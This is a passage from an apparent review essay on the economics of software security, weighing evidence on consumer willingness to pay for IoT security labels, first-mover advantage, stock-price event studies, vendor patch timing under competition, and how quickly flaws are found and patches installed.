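In *Are Consumers Willing to Pay for Security and Privacy of IoT Devices?*, Emami-Naeini, Dheenadhayalan and colleagues (2023) tried to reduce this bias by making the answers appear to matter. With funding from the US National Science Foundation and a Carnegie Mellon institute, they recruited 180 Americans through Prolific, a website that supplies paid research participants, and told them about a forthcoming $60 smart speaker or smoke detector. Participants chose between pairs of discount coupons. One pair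 might be a $35 coupon for a device that never received security updates and a $20 coupon for the same device with automatic updates, so anyone who chose the second gave up $15 for the updates.

The experiment used a multiple price list, a method that gives people a reason to answer honestly. Participants believed that the researchers would pick one of their choices at random and honour it, so a false answer could only leave them with a coupon they liked less.

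The first 130 participants judged one feature at a time. They valued having automatic updates rather than none at roughly $12, and having a changeable password rather than no access control at about $13. On average, they valued automatic updates nearly $6 more than manual ones, but 32% of them preferred manual updates, mostly because they wanted control or distrusted the manufacturer. Participants recognised that a second login step was safer than a password alone but would not pay extra for it because they found it a nuisance.

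The other 50 participants compared whole labels, each covering five features. They would pay $38.36 more for a device with the best label than for one with the worst, and $33.63 more than for one that disclosed nothing. Both premiums are more than half the product's $60 price.

There are several reasons to doubt that a shop could charge them:

- The device did not exist. Participants received a $10 bonus instead of a coupon, and even those who believed the story were giving up part of a discount rather than their own money.
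- Of the 250 people who completed the screening for the label comparison, only 68 went on to the main questions. The analysis also kept only participants who understood every term on the label, and in the first part of the study people who understood the terms would pay about $4 more.
- The amounts don't quite fit together. Participants valued the best label at $33.63 more than no information and the worst at about $23 less, which implies a gap of some $56 between best and worst, not $38. The choices stopped at $45, which may explain part of the difference.
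- In an earlier interview study by some of the same researchers, people claimed they would pay 10% to 30% extra to have security and privacy information before buying. The question was different, but a method meant to remove exaggeration has here produced a larger figure than simply asking.

The order of people's preferences is probably more reliable than the dollar amounts. *Which Privacy and Security Attributes Most Impact Consumers’ Risk Perception* had earlier surveyed 1,371 people about hypothetical purchases, and the later experiment found similar effects on how risky people thought each feature was and how willing they were to buy.

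Participants preferred a device with no information to one with a bad label, the finding that most weakens the case for voluntary labels. Fifteen of the 50 explained that they assumed an unlabelled device was much like others on the market. Under the theory, they should have assumed the worst. If buyers don't penalise a missing label, a vendor with poor security does better to leave it off, and insecure devices stay on the market. Emami-Naeini and colleagues therefore recommend making labels mandatory.

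Buyers also have to understand what they read. Before seeing the definitions, 60% of participants misread "no access control". Nearly all of them thought it meant the manufacturer had no control over the device, when it meant that users couldn't restrict who had access. A buyer who makes that mistake may pay extra for the less secure product.

Three of the five features on the labels concerned privacy, such as whether the manufacturer shared data with third parties, and privacy mainly protects the buyer. The experiment did not measure what people would pay to keep their speaker from being used in an attack on a stranger's website. If the externality argument is right, they would pay very little.

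### Evidence from actual sales

Experiments with real purchases are scarce. BETA, the Australian government's behavioural economics team, found that labels could improve people's choices of smart devices, but suggested working with a retailer to see whether this held for actual customers.

The closest thing to such a test is *IoT Market Dynamics* (Vetrivel, Bouwmeester and colleagues, 2024), which compares sales of connected devices with the security and privacy information that buyers could see. It links this information to higher sales, particularly for affordable devices when buyers can see it at the point of purchase. This counts against the strongest version of condition 2, that buyers ignore security whatever they are told.

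Sales data can't show why people bought, though, and Vetrivel and colleagues say the cause of the increase is unclear. A manufacturer that advertises its security may also make better products or have a more trusted name. To separate these explanations, a retailer would have to show the label to some randomly chosen customers and hide it from others. Even then, the experiment would measure the effect of what buyers saw on the page, and a product whose security is described well can still have weak security.

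### Surveys of developers and companies

Surveys can cover conditions that are hard to recreate in a laboratory, such as deadlines and managers. For *A Developer-Centric Study Exploring Mobile Application Security Practices and Challenges*, Peruma, Huo and colleagues (2024) invited 600 app developers through LinkedIn. They received 166 responses, 137 of them complete, and did not pay participants. The respondents rated security as highly important and said they often included features such as secure storage.

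Those answers may overstate developers' concern for security, because people who care about it are more likely to spend time on an unpaid survey about it, and few professionals will tell a researcher that they don't care. The hired freelancers show how far such answers can differ from the code developers write. Because the invitations went to individuals, the survey also can't show what share of apps came from companies that take security seriously.

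Earlier surveys reviewed by Peruma and colleagues give some support to the idea that commercial pressure matters. In one, 97 developers of health apps said their difficulties included tight budgets, lack of time and a belief that users weren't interested in security. Another combined 13 interviews with a survey of 228 developers and found that smaller companies were less likely to put strong protections in place, because they had fewer resources. This fits the model by Arora and colleagues, in which a small vendor has fewer customers to spread a fixed cost over. But lack of time can mean either a race against rivals or too much work for too few people, and the surveys don't separate the two.

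Industry surveys produce more dramatic numbers. In one by Checkmarx, a company that sells tools for finding vulnerabilities in code, 91% of companies said they had knowingly released vulnerable applications. A security vendor has an interest in making the problem look universal, and it chooses the questions and the headline figure. It can also reach people who already buy or are considering security products far more easily than a random sample of software companies. The admissions are still some evidence that companies do this, since they have little reason to invent them, but the 91% is a weak measure of how common the practice is.

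Even if the 91% figure is accurate, we can learn little from it about the argument for shipping first, because careful and careless vendors both knowingly release imperfect software. A company with hundreds of applications could truthfully answer yes after releasing one program with a minor flaw. In the worked example in the previous section, a vendor that bore all the losses still stopped testing with $8 million of expected losses left. A more useful survey would ask how serious the known flaws were, how long the company took to fix them, and whether it would have waited if no rival had been close behind.

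### From individuals to firms

The password experiments assigned instructions at random, so they give good evidence that individual programmers deliver different code when asked to make it secure. But in a firm, other people also determine what ships. A manager writes the requirements, a colleague may review the code, and someone else sets the release date. The firm can make the instruction a permanent rule or, if it is in a hurry, overrule a programmer who wants more time. The programmers in the experiments faced no rival, no release date and no later sale that depended on the quality of the code.

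The label experiments also leave out the market. They hold the device and its list price fixed and measure what one buyer would give up for better security, but real vendors would respond to labels by changing their prices and products. In de Cornière and Taylor's model, firms that charge a price and compete for the same customers may even invest less in security when more buyers can see it, because better security leads to a price war. So even if the premium of $12 per buyer is real, we can't infer from it how much security vendors would supply.

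## Statistical studies of share prices, patch times and competition

How much security a vendor supplies depends on what it gains by shipping early and what it loses when attackers get in. Both are hard to reproduce in a laboratory, so economists have used the records of real companies: which firms entered a market first and which survived, how a vendor's share price moved on the day a flaw became public, and how many days the vendor took to issue a patch. Because none of these was assigned at random, a firm that enters early or patches fast may differ from its rivals in many other ways, and most of the disputes are about whether a comparison is fair.

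### Does the first firm keep its lead?

Before 1993, the statistics clearly pointed to an advantage in moving first. Most came from PIMS, a database in which businesses described their own market position. In studies that used PIMS, pioneers had an average market share of 29%. Late entrants had 12% in one of these studies, which covered consumer goods. About 70% of market leaders were pioneers.

Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, argued that these figures overstated pioneers' success. The database covered only businesses that had survived, so the average left out pioneers that had gone bankrupt. It also relied on one person in each business to say whether the business had been "one of the pioneers", and 52% said yes, including several competitors in the same product category. Once the real pioneer has failed and been forgotten, people at a successful firm can easily come to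 think that it was first.

Golder and Tellis used published records of about 500 brands in 50 product categories, and counted only the first firm to sell in each category as the pioneer. They found that 53% of these pioneers survived, with an average market share much lower than earlier studies had found. Early market leaders entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer and did much better in the long run. The gap was shorter in mainframe computers, where Remington-Rand sold a Univac to the US Census Bureau in 1951, IBM made its first sale in 1953, and IBM dominated the market by 1955.

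Followers can copy what works, avoid the pioneer's mistakes and sell to customers whom the pioneer has already persuaded to want the product. Lieberman and Montgomery (2012), in *First-mover/pioneer strategies*, cite an older finding that imitators could duplicate a patented innovation for about 65% of the pioneer's cost.

But Lieberman and Montgomery also dispute how Golder and Tellis drew their categories. Golder and Tellis classed Xerox as a follower in copiers, while Lieberman and Montgomery regard it as the pioneer of plain-paper copiers. The dispute has no clear answer, because almost any successful firm was first in something if the category is narrow enough.

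A more serious problem for condition 1 is that an average over 50 categories is weak evidence about software. Lieberman and Montgomery say that being first helps only where a specific mechanism protects the lead, and they list four: technology that rivals can't copy, scarce resources that the first firm can acquire, switching costs, and network effects. Anderson's argument relies mainly on the last two, and Lieberman and Montgomery say that network effects are most common in information technology. Pioneers could therefore fail half the time in general and still do well in operating systems.

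Even where pioneers survive, their advantage tends to shrink. *The Impact of Leadtime and Years of Competitive Rivalry on Pioneer Market Share Advantages* covers 34 categories of frequently purchased consumer goods. Pioneers with a longer head start had a larger advantage, but after more than two decades the second entrants had caught up. In another study that Lieberman and Montgomery describe, pioneers were more profitable for the first 12 to 14 years and followers were more profitable afterwards. Twelve years of higher profits would be enough for most software vendors, so "lasting" in condition 1 need not mean permanent.

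Market leadership, as opposed to being first, can last much longer than that. Of 25 brands that led their categories in 1923, 19 still led in 1983, according to a comparison by the magazine *Advertising Age* that Golder and Tellis reproduce. The brands sold products such as chewing gum, bacon and canned soup, which have hardly any network effects. The time to hurry may therefore be when a leader is about to emerge, which can be years after the first product goes on sale.

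The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis have questioned whether lock-in is strong enough to support this argument. In *Winners, Losers & Microsoft* (1999), they compared software market shares with ratings in computer magazines and argued that customers moved to better products. Lotus 1-2-3 and WordPerfect, for example, lost commanding leads to Microsoft's Excel and Word. If users leave inferior products that readily, rushing out a first version is a poor investment.

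This is a good objection to the idea that an early lead protects a vendor from everything. It is weaker for security, which a magazine reviewer can't easily judge. If condition 2 holds, users may abandon a clumsy product quickly but stay with an insecure one for years.

Pioneering can also look better than it is, because skilled firms may be more able to enter early and would have done well whenever they entered. Lieberman and Montgomery give the example of Samsung, which was first to market with successive generations of memory chips because it had already developed the technical ability, and then reinvested the profits to be first again.

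None of these studies measures how much it would cost a vendor to delay a half-tested product by another three months. That cost is d in the formula for the best delay, and a comparison of firms that entered 13 years apart can't supply it. Managers have to guess, and if they wrongly believe that condition 1 holds, they will hurry as much as if it did. Lieberman and Montgomery recall that during the dot-com boom, companies and venture capitalists raced to be first without asking what would protect their lead.

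Golder and Tellis later extended their work to 66 markets. In an article for MarketingProfs, they concluded that companies that stake everything on being first to market too often rush out incomplete and flawed products. They call this a disastrous strategy, whereas Anderson, who described the same behaviour, thought it rational.

### What investors expect a flaw to cost the vendor

Condition 3 is about who bears the losses from a security failure. Nobody has a full account of those losses, so researchers have studied how a vendor's share price changes when a vulnerability becomes public. If investors expect the vendor to lose sales or pay for expensive repairs, the price should fall.

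Shares move every day for all sorts of reasons, and an event study tries to remove the most common one, which is the movement of the market as a whole. The researcher first uses earlier trading days to estimate how the share normally moves with the market. If M is the market's return on the day of the announcement and R is the share's own return, the unexplained part, or abnormal return, is

R − (α + βM)

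where α and β come from the earlier days. Suppose a vendor's shares usually rise 1.2% when the market rises 1%, so β is 1.2 and α is about zero. On the day of the announcement the market rises 0.5% and the vendor's shares fall 0.2%. Investors would have expected a rise of 0.6%, so the abnormal return is −0.8%.

One such figure means little on its own, because a share can easily move by 2% or 3% on a day without news, so the method averages over many announcements. If the unexplained movement is typically 2.5%, the average over 147 announcements has a typical error of about 0.2 percentage points, and an average fall of 0.6% is unlikely to be chance. With 30 announcements, the error would be nearly 0.5 points and the same fall could well be chance.

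Telang and Wattal (2007) applied this method to 147 announcements in *An Empirical Analysis of the Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on Firm Stock Price*. The vendor's shares fell by an average of about 0.6% on the day of the announcement, a loss of $0.86 billion in market value. The fall was larger when the vendor had no patch ready, and larger in competitive markets.

The $0.86 billion figure is large mostly because some of the vendors were large. A 0.6% share of a company's value is $0.86 billion if the company is worth about $143 billion, and $6 million if it is worth $1 billion.

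To calculate λ, the vendor's share of the losses, from this result, we would also need to know the total losses, which share prices don't measure. If the vendor lost $0.86 billion from a typical flaw in the sample, λ would be 0.43 if the flaw caused $2 billion of losses altogether, but less than 0.09 if it caused $10 billion. Part of the fall in the share price may also come from customers moving to a rival, which costs the vendor money but isn't a loss to society. The share price is therefore better evidence of how strongly the market punishes a vendor than of how losses are divided.

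Even as a measure of punishment, the 0.6% fall per announcement could be too low or too high. Investors already know that software has flaws, and a vendor with a bad reputation will have a lower share price before its next flaw is announced. The price reacts only to how much worse the news is than investors expected, so the full cost of being insecure could be greater than 0.6% per announcement. The figure could also be too high, because flaws whose announcements investors notice are likely to be worse than average, and a fall on one day may reverse the next week.

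Still, the result rules out the most extreme version of condition 3, in which the vendor loses nothing. Whether the loss is large enough to change the vendor's behaviour depends on how much it gained by releasing early. A vendor that expects an early release to raise its value by 5% could absorb the losses from eight average announcements and still gain overall.

The larger fall in share prices in competitive markets is some evidence against condition 5. It suggests that investors expect customers to leave when they have alternatives, so competition makes insecurity more expensive for the vendor. The same result supports the argument about dominance, since a vendor with locked-in customers has less to fear from bad news. The larger fall when there is no patch gives vendors a reason to keep a flaw quiet until they have one, which they are also expected to do under coordinated disclosure.

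Hovav and D'Arcy's *The Impact of Virus Attack Announcements on the Market Value of Firms* is an event study of 15 years of announcements. It found that the market generally did not penalise companies that viruses had attacked. Telang and Wattal's findings can also be true, because they studied the vendors of flawed software rather than the companies attacked.

It is also hard to tell from the null result who bore the losses. The attacks may have done little damage, or the damage may have fallen on customers. An event study also subtracts the movement of the whole market, so if a virus hits most large companies in the same week, the calculation leaves out some of the harm.

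### Vendors patch faster once a flaw is public

A vendor that learns of a flaw privately can decide for itself how urgent the repair is. Publication puts pressure on the vendor because attackers and customers then know about the flaw too. Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang (2010) measured how publication affects patching in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*. They studied 420 vulnerabilities, some of which affected several vendors' products, for a total of 1,429 vulnerability-vendor pairs.

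At any given moment, a vendor that had not yet patched a flaw was about two and a half times as likely to release a patch if the flaw was public. This does not mean that two and a half times as many flaws eventually get a patch. For example, a vendor with a 1% chance of patching a secret flaw on any given day would take 100 days on average. Disclosure would raise the daily chance to 2.5% and cut the average to 40 days. From the actual data, Arora, Krishnan and their co-authors estimated that instant disclosure would bring patches forward by 35 days.

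This is some of the best evidence that vendors' incentives, and not just technical difficulty, determine how quickly they repair flaws. The flaw and the work of fixing it are the same before and after publication, so if vendors can move faster when others are watching, they could have moved faster before. Condition 4 is that repair works "well enough", and while a flaw is private, the vendor decides what that means.

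How much disclosure speeds up patching is less certain, because disclosure dates are not random. A researcher may publish a flaw when the vendor has almost finished the patch, and publication will then appear to cause a patch that was coming anyway.

In Jo's study of web browsers, patches came about 49 days sooner when disclosure happened within the agreed period than when it happened later. Google's Project Zero, one of the three research programmes that supplied the flaws, publishes when a patch comes out or after 90 days, whichever is earlier, so a vendor that patches on day 20 causes a prompt disclosure. At least some of the 49-day difference must therefore come from fast patches leading to early disclosure, and not the reverse.

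A faster patch also doesn't necessarily mean less harm. If instant disclosure cuts the wait for a patch from 75 days to 40, attackers have 40 days when the flaw is public and no fix is available. The vendor's response is evidence about its incentives, but is not enough to determine when researchers should publish.

### Two studies of rivals, with opposite answers

Competition might also make vendors patch faster. Different vendors' products often contain the same flaw, and the number of affected vendors varies from one flaw to the next. Arora, Forman and colleagues (2010) used this variation in *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities*. They found that vendors patched faster when other vendors had the same flaw, whether those vendors were rivals in the same market or were in a different market.

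The explanation for the second finding is that a patch reveals the flaw it fixes. Suppose a router maker and a database maker use the same faulty code. When the router maker releases its patch, attackers can study it to learn how to attack the database. The database maker therefore has a reason to release its own patch first, or soon after, even though the two companies don't compete for customers.

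In an earlier version of the work, *Competitive and Strategic Effects in the Timing of Patch Release* (2005), Arora, Forman and colleagues estimated that the threat of disclosure by another affected vendor brought a patch forward by about 24 days, and that competition for customers brought it forward by 52 days. They also found that a product with 10% higher sales got its patch about two and a half days earlier. This fits the model in *Sell First, Fix Later*, where a vendor with more customers has more reason to pay the fixed cost of a patch.

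Jo found the reverse for browsers, where a maker with one fewer competitor patched flaws about five days sooner, after allowing for the type and severity of the flaw, the age of the software, the vendor, the timing of disclosure and the general trend over time. Jo measured the days from report to patch for 586 flaws that three research programmes had reported to browser makers between 2007 and 2016. The average was 100 days. Jo (2024) reports a result in the same direction for 2009 to 2018 in *The Impact of Competition Intensity on Software Security*.

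This finding is unusual, because Jo points out that studies of airlines, banks, hotels and legal services had all found that more competition improved quality. But it agrees with Jo's own model, in which a firm with many rivals gains few users by being slightly more secure.

Five days is a small effect compared with an average of 100 days, and the statistical margin runs from about one day to ten. Differences between browser makers were larger, with Firefox patches coming about 25 days sooner than Internet Explorer patches.

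The makeup of the sample is a better reason for doubt than the size of the effect. Internet Explorer accounts for roughly three quarters of the flaws (441), although it had only 29% of browser flaws in the US government's vulnerability database over the period. Chrome had slightly more flaws than Internet Explorer in that database, but only 32 in Jo's sample. The result therefore largely reflects whether Microsoft patched faster when it had fewer competitors.

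The number of competitors also varied only by quarter, so every flaw reported in the same quarter has the same figure. Ten years contain 40 quarters, so there are far fewer than 586 independent observations of competition. Anything else that changed at Microsoft in the same quarters could also be mistaken for an effect of competition.

Jo counts any browser with more than 0.5% of the market as a competitor, even though the four largest had over 80% between them. If a minor browser slips from 0.6% to 0.4%, the market has one fewer competitor by this count, but the change probably makes no difference to Microsoft. Jo's second measure, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, deals with this problem by adding up the squares of the market shares, so that tiny firms barely matter. Four equal firms score 0.25 and a monopoly scores 1. A rise of 0.1 in the index was associated with patches about nine days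 sooner, which makes the result more credible than the browser count alone would.

### The dominant browser

Jo also tested whether the effect was different for a dominant browser, meaning one with at least 40% of the market, which was true of about 13% of the cases. In one type of regression, designed for counts of days, having one fewer competitor was associated with 7% shorter patch times for other browsers, but the coefficients imply 21% longer patch times for a dominant one. This would mean that a dominant vendor patches more slowly when it has fewer rivals, as critics of Microsoft had long feared.

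But this result is fragile. In an ordinary regression on the same data, the difference between dominant browsers and others could be due to chance. The count regressions do show a difference, but they also show severe flaws taking longer to patch than mild ones, the opposite of Jo's main results. That version of the model probably has a problem, and it isn't enough to support the finding on dominance.

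### Why both studies might be right

The two studies disagree partly because they mean different things by competition.

| | Arora and colleagues | Jo |
|---|---|---|
| Who counts as competition | Other vendors with the same flaw, whether or not they sell a similar product | Other browsers in the market, whether or not they have the flaw |
| What varies | The number of affected vendors, from flaw to flaw | The number of browsers, from quarter to quarter |
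| Products | Many kinds of software, 2000–2003 | Free web browsers, 2007–2016 |
| Result | More competition, faster patches | More competition, slower patches |

If eight browsers are on the market and a flaw is in code that only Internet Explorer uses, Microsoft faces a lot of competition by Jo's measure. It faces none by the other measure, because no other vendor has the flaw to fix.

A flaw shared by several vendors makes them unusually easy to compare. If three companies learn of the same problem in March, and two patch it in April and the third in July, any attentive customer can see which was slow. When a flaw affects only one browser, a user may hear that Microsoft took 100 days to fix it, but cannot easily tell whether another company would have taken 50.

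One plausible explanation is that competition speeds up patching when customers can compare vendors, and has little effect or even slows it when they can't. This matches the economic models, in which the effect of competition depends heavily on whether buyers can see how secure a product is. It remains a conjecture, because the studies also differ in period, in products and in whether customers paid, and any of these differences could explain their conflicting results.

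### Patch times don't measure security at release

Condition 5 is that competition makes vendors do less security work before release. Both studies measure the work vendors do after release, and one kind of work can increase while the other decreases.

A vendor that patches each flaw faster can still leave its customers waiting longer for patches overall if its product has more flaws. In a hypothetical example, one vendor tests for six months, ships with 10 flaws and takes 60 days to patch each one after learning of it. Another ships immediately with 100 flaws and takes 20 days to patch each. Summed over all flaws, the second vendor's customers wait 2,000 days for patches, compared with 600 for the first vendor's, and they have ten times as many patches to install.

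In *Sell First, Fix Later*, competition encourages the second strategy. We should therefore expect faster patches under competition if condition 5 is true, but we should also expect them if competition makes vendors more careful in general. The finding by Arora and colleagues can't show which explanation is right, and the opposite finding couldn't either. Jo's browser makers might have patched slowly in crowded markets because their staff were busy with new features, or because they had tested well and only the difficult flaws were left.

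A direct test would compare how many serious flaws products contain at launch, with and without a rival close behind. Giving the same team of testers the same number of hours with each product at launch would be fairer than counting the flaws people report later, because popular products attract more scrutiny. It would also be fairer to compare successive versions from one vendor, only some of which it released in a race with a rival.

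## Measurements of repair after release

Condition 4 is that repair after release is cheap for the vendor and works well enough. To repair a flaw, someone has to find it, the vendor has to write a patch, and users have to install the patch. The patch times in the last section cover only the second of these steps. Researchers have also measured how long flaws stay hidden and how long users take to install patches. Both periods are usually much longer than the time it takes to write a patch.

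### Do products run out of flaws?

"Getting it right by version 3" assumes that a product has a limited stock of flaws and that repair uses it up. Eric Rescorla cast doubt on this in 2004, when he found no convincing fall in the rate of new vulnerability reports for three of the four operating systems he examined. Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Milk or Wine*, tested the assumption again with better data on OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers have long put security first. They searched old source code by hand to find when each flaw had entered the product. Their data cover 7.5 years and fifteen versions, starting in May 1998.

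People reported 140 flaws during the study period, and 87 of them (62%) were already in the first version studied. At least 61% of the lines in the last version had not changed since the first, so the old code had about as many flaws as its share of the product would suggest.

Reports of these original flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second. A statistical model that fitted the data suggests that about two thirds of the original flaws had been found by the end, which would leave roughly 40 still hidden. But half of the reported flaws took more than two and a half years to be found. OpenBSD releases a new version every six months, and when the third version in the study came out, only 16 of the 87 reported flaws had been found.

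The fall could also mean that fewer people were looking, because vulnerability reports don't record how many people searched or for how long. OpenBSD is a poor example of shipping first, since its developers had carried out an extensive security audit before the study began and had repaired many flaws without reporting them. Ozment and Schechter chose it partly because its developers were careful, reasoning that if even OpenBSD showed no decline, less carefully developed products presumably wouldn't either. We can't infer from a decline in OpenBSD that a hurried vendor's product will improve in the same way.

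In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the work to 22 years of OpenBSD and added nine years of the Firefox browser. In both products, the number of known flaws per line of code mostly fell from version to version, but the number per line of newly written code went up and down with no clear trend. Both products therefore improved because people kept removing old flaws, not because programmers had learned to make fewer new ones.

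| | OpenBSD, 1998–2020 | Firefox, 2011–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws in the data | 263 | 1,630 |
| Half of flaws lasted longer than | 477 days | 308 days |
| A tenth of flaws lasted longer than | 7.3 years | 4.2 years |
| Average hidden flaws per million lines | 3.9 | 45.9 |

Much of the apparent improvement from two and a half years to OpenBSD's 477 days may come from the method. When Ozment and Schechter were unsure when a flaw had entered the code, they chose the earliest possible date. The figures in the table use the latest possible date, which makes flaws look younger. Recent versions also look safer than they are, because nobody has yet found the flaws that will take years to surface.

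Firefox had about twelve times as many hidden flaws per line as OpenBSD, but its flaws were removed sooner. Far more people use Firefox, so far more people search it for flaws, and Mozilla pays them for what they find. The same code in a less popular product would have had fewer flaws recorded in the table, so these figures are not a reliable comparison between repairing later and securing first.

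Not every study finds a decline. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, looked at fixes in Mozilla's products and in two widely used web server programs, Apache httpd and Tomcat. If flaws were running out, fixes should have become rarer. The rates for the two server programs did not fall, and Mozilla's fell only because its developers had moved their work to another repository. These counts include flaws in new code, so they fit the OpenBSD results. A vendor can fix the flaws in its first version and still have as many to fix, because each new version adds more.

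Neuhaus and Plattner also found that developers needed only one fix for most vulnerabilities. That is good evidence for condition 4, at least for the patches themselves.

### The quiet months after a release

Reports of ordinary bugs peak soon after a product's release, when nobody has yet removed the easy flaws. Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010) found in *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* that reports of vulnerabilities often don't. They studied 700 releases of 38 popular programs and compared the time from release to the first publicly reported vulnerability with the time from the first vulnerability to the second. The first interval was longer in 431 releases (62%). The median time to the first vulnerability was 110 days.

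The 62% is less striking than it sounds, because the first gap would be longer half the time if flaws turned up at random at a steady rate. The releases also aren't independent, since many are successive versions of the same program and share flaws. But the usual theory predicts a figure well below 50%, and the data don't support that.

Clark, Frei and their co-authors think attackers need time to learn how a product works. In their data, 77% of the first flaws found in new versions also affected earlier versions, so these were not easily spotted mistakes in new code. About a fifth of new versions shipped with a flaw that was already public.

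A quiet period before the first flaw is reported makes shipping early more attractive. The vendor collects more than three months of revenue before that report, and a reviewer who tests the product in its first month has no public flaw to write about. However, most of the 700 releases were updates to existing products, so the period could be quite different for a completely new one.

Firefox later provided something close to an experiment on whether faster shipping produces more flaws. In June 2011 Mozilla began releasing a new version every six weeks. From early 2012 it also offered large organisations a slow version that received almost nothing but security fixes for a year. Clark, Collis and colleagues (2014), in *Moving Targets*, compared the two. Each fast version added 290,000 lines of code on average, so they expected it to have many more flaws. Over the same period, people found 465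 flaws in the fast versions and 420 in the slow ones, and the two shared all but 45 of these.

This result is surprisingly good for fast releases, but it reflects how quickly people find flaws more than how many there are. Half of the Firefox flaws in Shi and colleagues' data lasted longer than 308 days, which is more than seven release cycles. A six-week count will miss most of the flaws in new code, and those flaws carry over into the next version. Across all versions, reports rose from an average of 22 every six weeks before the change to 30 afterwards. Most were for flaws in older code, so the new releases probably didn't cause the increase.

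Each of Mozilla's rapid releases went through six weeks of development, six of stabilising and six of public testing, so they weren't rushed in the way Anderson's "ship it on Tuesday" suggests. The blog post *Rapid releases and security* argues that the schedule even reduced the pressure on developers, because a feature that missed one release could go into the next six weeks later. However, *On Rapid Releases and Software Testing* (Mäntylä, Khomh and colleagues, 2013) cites early research in which rapid releases fixed a smaller proportion of reported bugs. The Firefox evidence supports releasing often in small steps, but it doesn't show what happens when a vendor cuts its testing to beat a rival.

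### How long users take to install patches

Vendors can fix flaws quickly when they want to. Mozilla's *Rapidly Leveling up Firefox Security* describes how the company took less than 21 hours to fix a flaw revealed at a hacking contest.

*The Attack of the Clones* (2015), by Nappa, Johnson and colleagues, is the largest study cited here of how quickly users install patches. They used records from Symantec's security software on 8.4 million computers to follow 1,593 vulnerabilities in ten Windows programs, including Chrome, Firefox, Word and Adobe Reader. Patching began within a week of disclosure for 77% of the vulnerabilities, but users were much slower to install the patches. Typically, no more than 14% of the vulnerable computers had the patch by the day an exploit appeared, in cases where the records showed that date.

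Across the ten programs, patches took an average of 45 days to reach half of the computers and far longer to reach the last ones. Chrome, which updates automatically, did better than any other program, but its patches still took 246 days to reach 90% of vulnerable computers and 447 days to reach 95%.

An earlier study found that 97% of Chrome browsers in use were up to date within 21 days. Both results can be right, because the earlier study counted only browsers that were visiting websites, while Nappa and colleagues also counted copies that people had installed and forgotten. Attackers can still exploit forgotten copies. If a user has an up-to-date Flash player in the browser but an old one inside another program, an attacker can send a video file that opens in the old one. Nappa and colleagues demonstrated two attacks of this kind.

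Automatic updates helped, but less than one might hope. The time to patch half of all computers fell from 97 days to 62 for Adobe Reader, and from 26 to 20 for Firefox. Other changes may explain some of the drop, since vendors introduced automatic updates only in later versions. People who knew the dangers also patched faster. Half of the computers with security analysts' tools on them were patched within 18 days, although there were only 369 of these computers.

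These figures end in 2012, and more programs now update themselves. Each version of the messaging app Signal even stops working 90 days after its release. Automatic updates are harder to use on a company's servers, where a faulty patch can stop the business.

Repair can be cheap for a vendor partly because users do much of the work and the vendor doesn't pay for their time. Nappa and colleagues cite an older estimate that a typical Windows user had to deal with 14 separate update systems to keep a computer fully patched.

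The measurements also leave out flaws that never become public. Vasek and Castellucci (2025), in *Strategically Holding Back Bugs and Patches*, list reasons why vendors leave known flaws unfixed. A fix may cost a lot and prevent little harm, or break something customers rely on. An engineer may expect to have left the company before anyone exploits the flaw, and a start-up may need to release its product before its money runs out. People who find flaws also have reasons to keep them secret, such as selling them. Castellucci worked out the details of one serious flaw in Apple's software after colleagues heard a man in a bar boasting that he would sell it to a British intelligence agency for "half a million". Apple then fixed it.

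### Attackers, testers and a million bugs

Anderson used some simple arithmetic in 2001 to explain why repair favours the attacker. Suppose a large product has a million bugs, all equally hard to find, and a tester would need a billion hours on average to find any particular one. An attacker who puts in 1,000 hours can expect to find one bug, because

1,000,000 × 1,000 / 1,000,000,000 = 1

A defender who puts in 10 million hours, 10,000 times as many as the attacker, finds about 10,000 bugs. That is 1% of the total, so there is a 99% chance that the defender has missed the attacker's bug. (Anderson's paper prints 100,000 bugs and 10%, but those figures would need 100 million hours.)

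Now suppose that better tools multiply the hours of both sides by the same amount. The chance that the defender misses any one bug after h hours is e^(−h/1,000,000,000), which gives these results:

| Both sides' hours multiplied by | Bugs the attacker finds | Share of all bugs the defender finds | Attacker's bugs that the defender has missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1% | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 10% | 9 |
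| 100 | 100 | 63% | 37 |
| 500 | 500 | 99.3% | 3 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 99.995% | 0.05 |

More searching at first makes the defender's position worse, because the attacker finds more bugs and the defender still hasn't found enough of the total to cover them. The attacker's advantage peaks at 100 times the original amount of searching, then shrinks as the defender runs out of bugs to find. The defender gets back to the starting point at about 650 times the original amount, and at 1,000 times the attacker usually has no bugs left to exploit.

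The recovery depends on two generous assumptions, one of which is that all bugs are equally hard to find. If a tenth of them took a hundred times as long to find, even after a thousandfold increase the attacker would still have about one bug that the defender had not found, which is no better than at the start.

The table's other assumption, that every bug the defender finds is repaired, matters more. If the vendor repairs only 90% of them, an attacker in the table's bottom row has about 100 usable bugs instead of 0.05. Past a certain point, extra searching does little for the defender unless repair keeps up.

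Anderson considered three possible solutions. The first is that perhaps only 1% of bugs affect security, but an attacker would then need only a hundred times as many hours, which a group of volunteers could supply. The second is that a single change can sometimes remove a whole class of bugs, as when a new compiler (the program that turns source code into a working application) blocks a common type of error. The third is for the vendor to make the part of the system that enforces security small enough to check completely. Anderson doubted that platform vendors would do this while still trying to attract developers. The second and third solutions are more promising, but both are design choices that are much easier to make before release.

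### Finding flaws in bulk in 2026

*Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (Clubic, November 2026) reports that researchers and vendors had recorded more than 100,000 vulnerabilities that year by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. It also finds that attackers exploit about 1.4% of recorded flaws, about the same share as before.

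Even if the share of flaws exploited stays at 1.4%, the number exploited grows with the total. At that rate, about 1,400 of the 100,000 flaws are exploited, while the 2025 total would have produced fewer than 700. The share could also rise later, since attackers often take a while to exploit a flaw. However, many of the 100,000 had probably been in products for years, like the original flaws in OpenBSD, and their discovery gives vendors a chance to remove them.

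Anderson's table could be used to tell whether this searching is helping yet. In his model, the chance that the defender already knows about an attacker's bug equals the share of all bugs the defender has found. If new attacks mostly use bugs that defenders had already found themselves, the industry is near the bottom of the table. If most of those bugs are new to defenders, it is still near the top, where more searching makes things worse.

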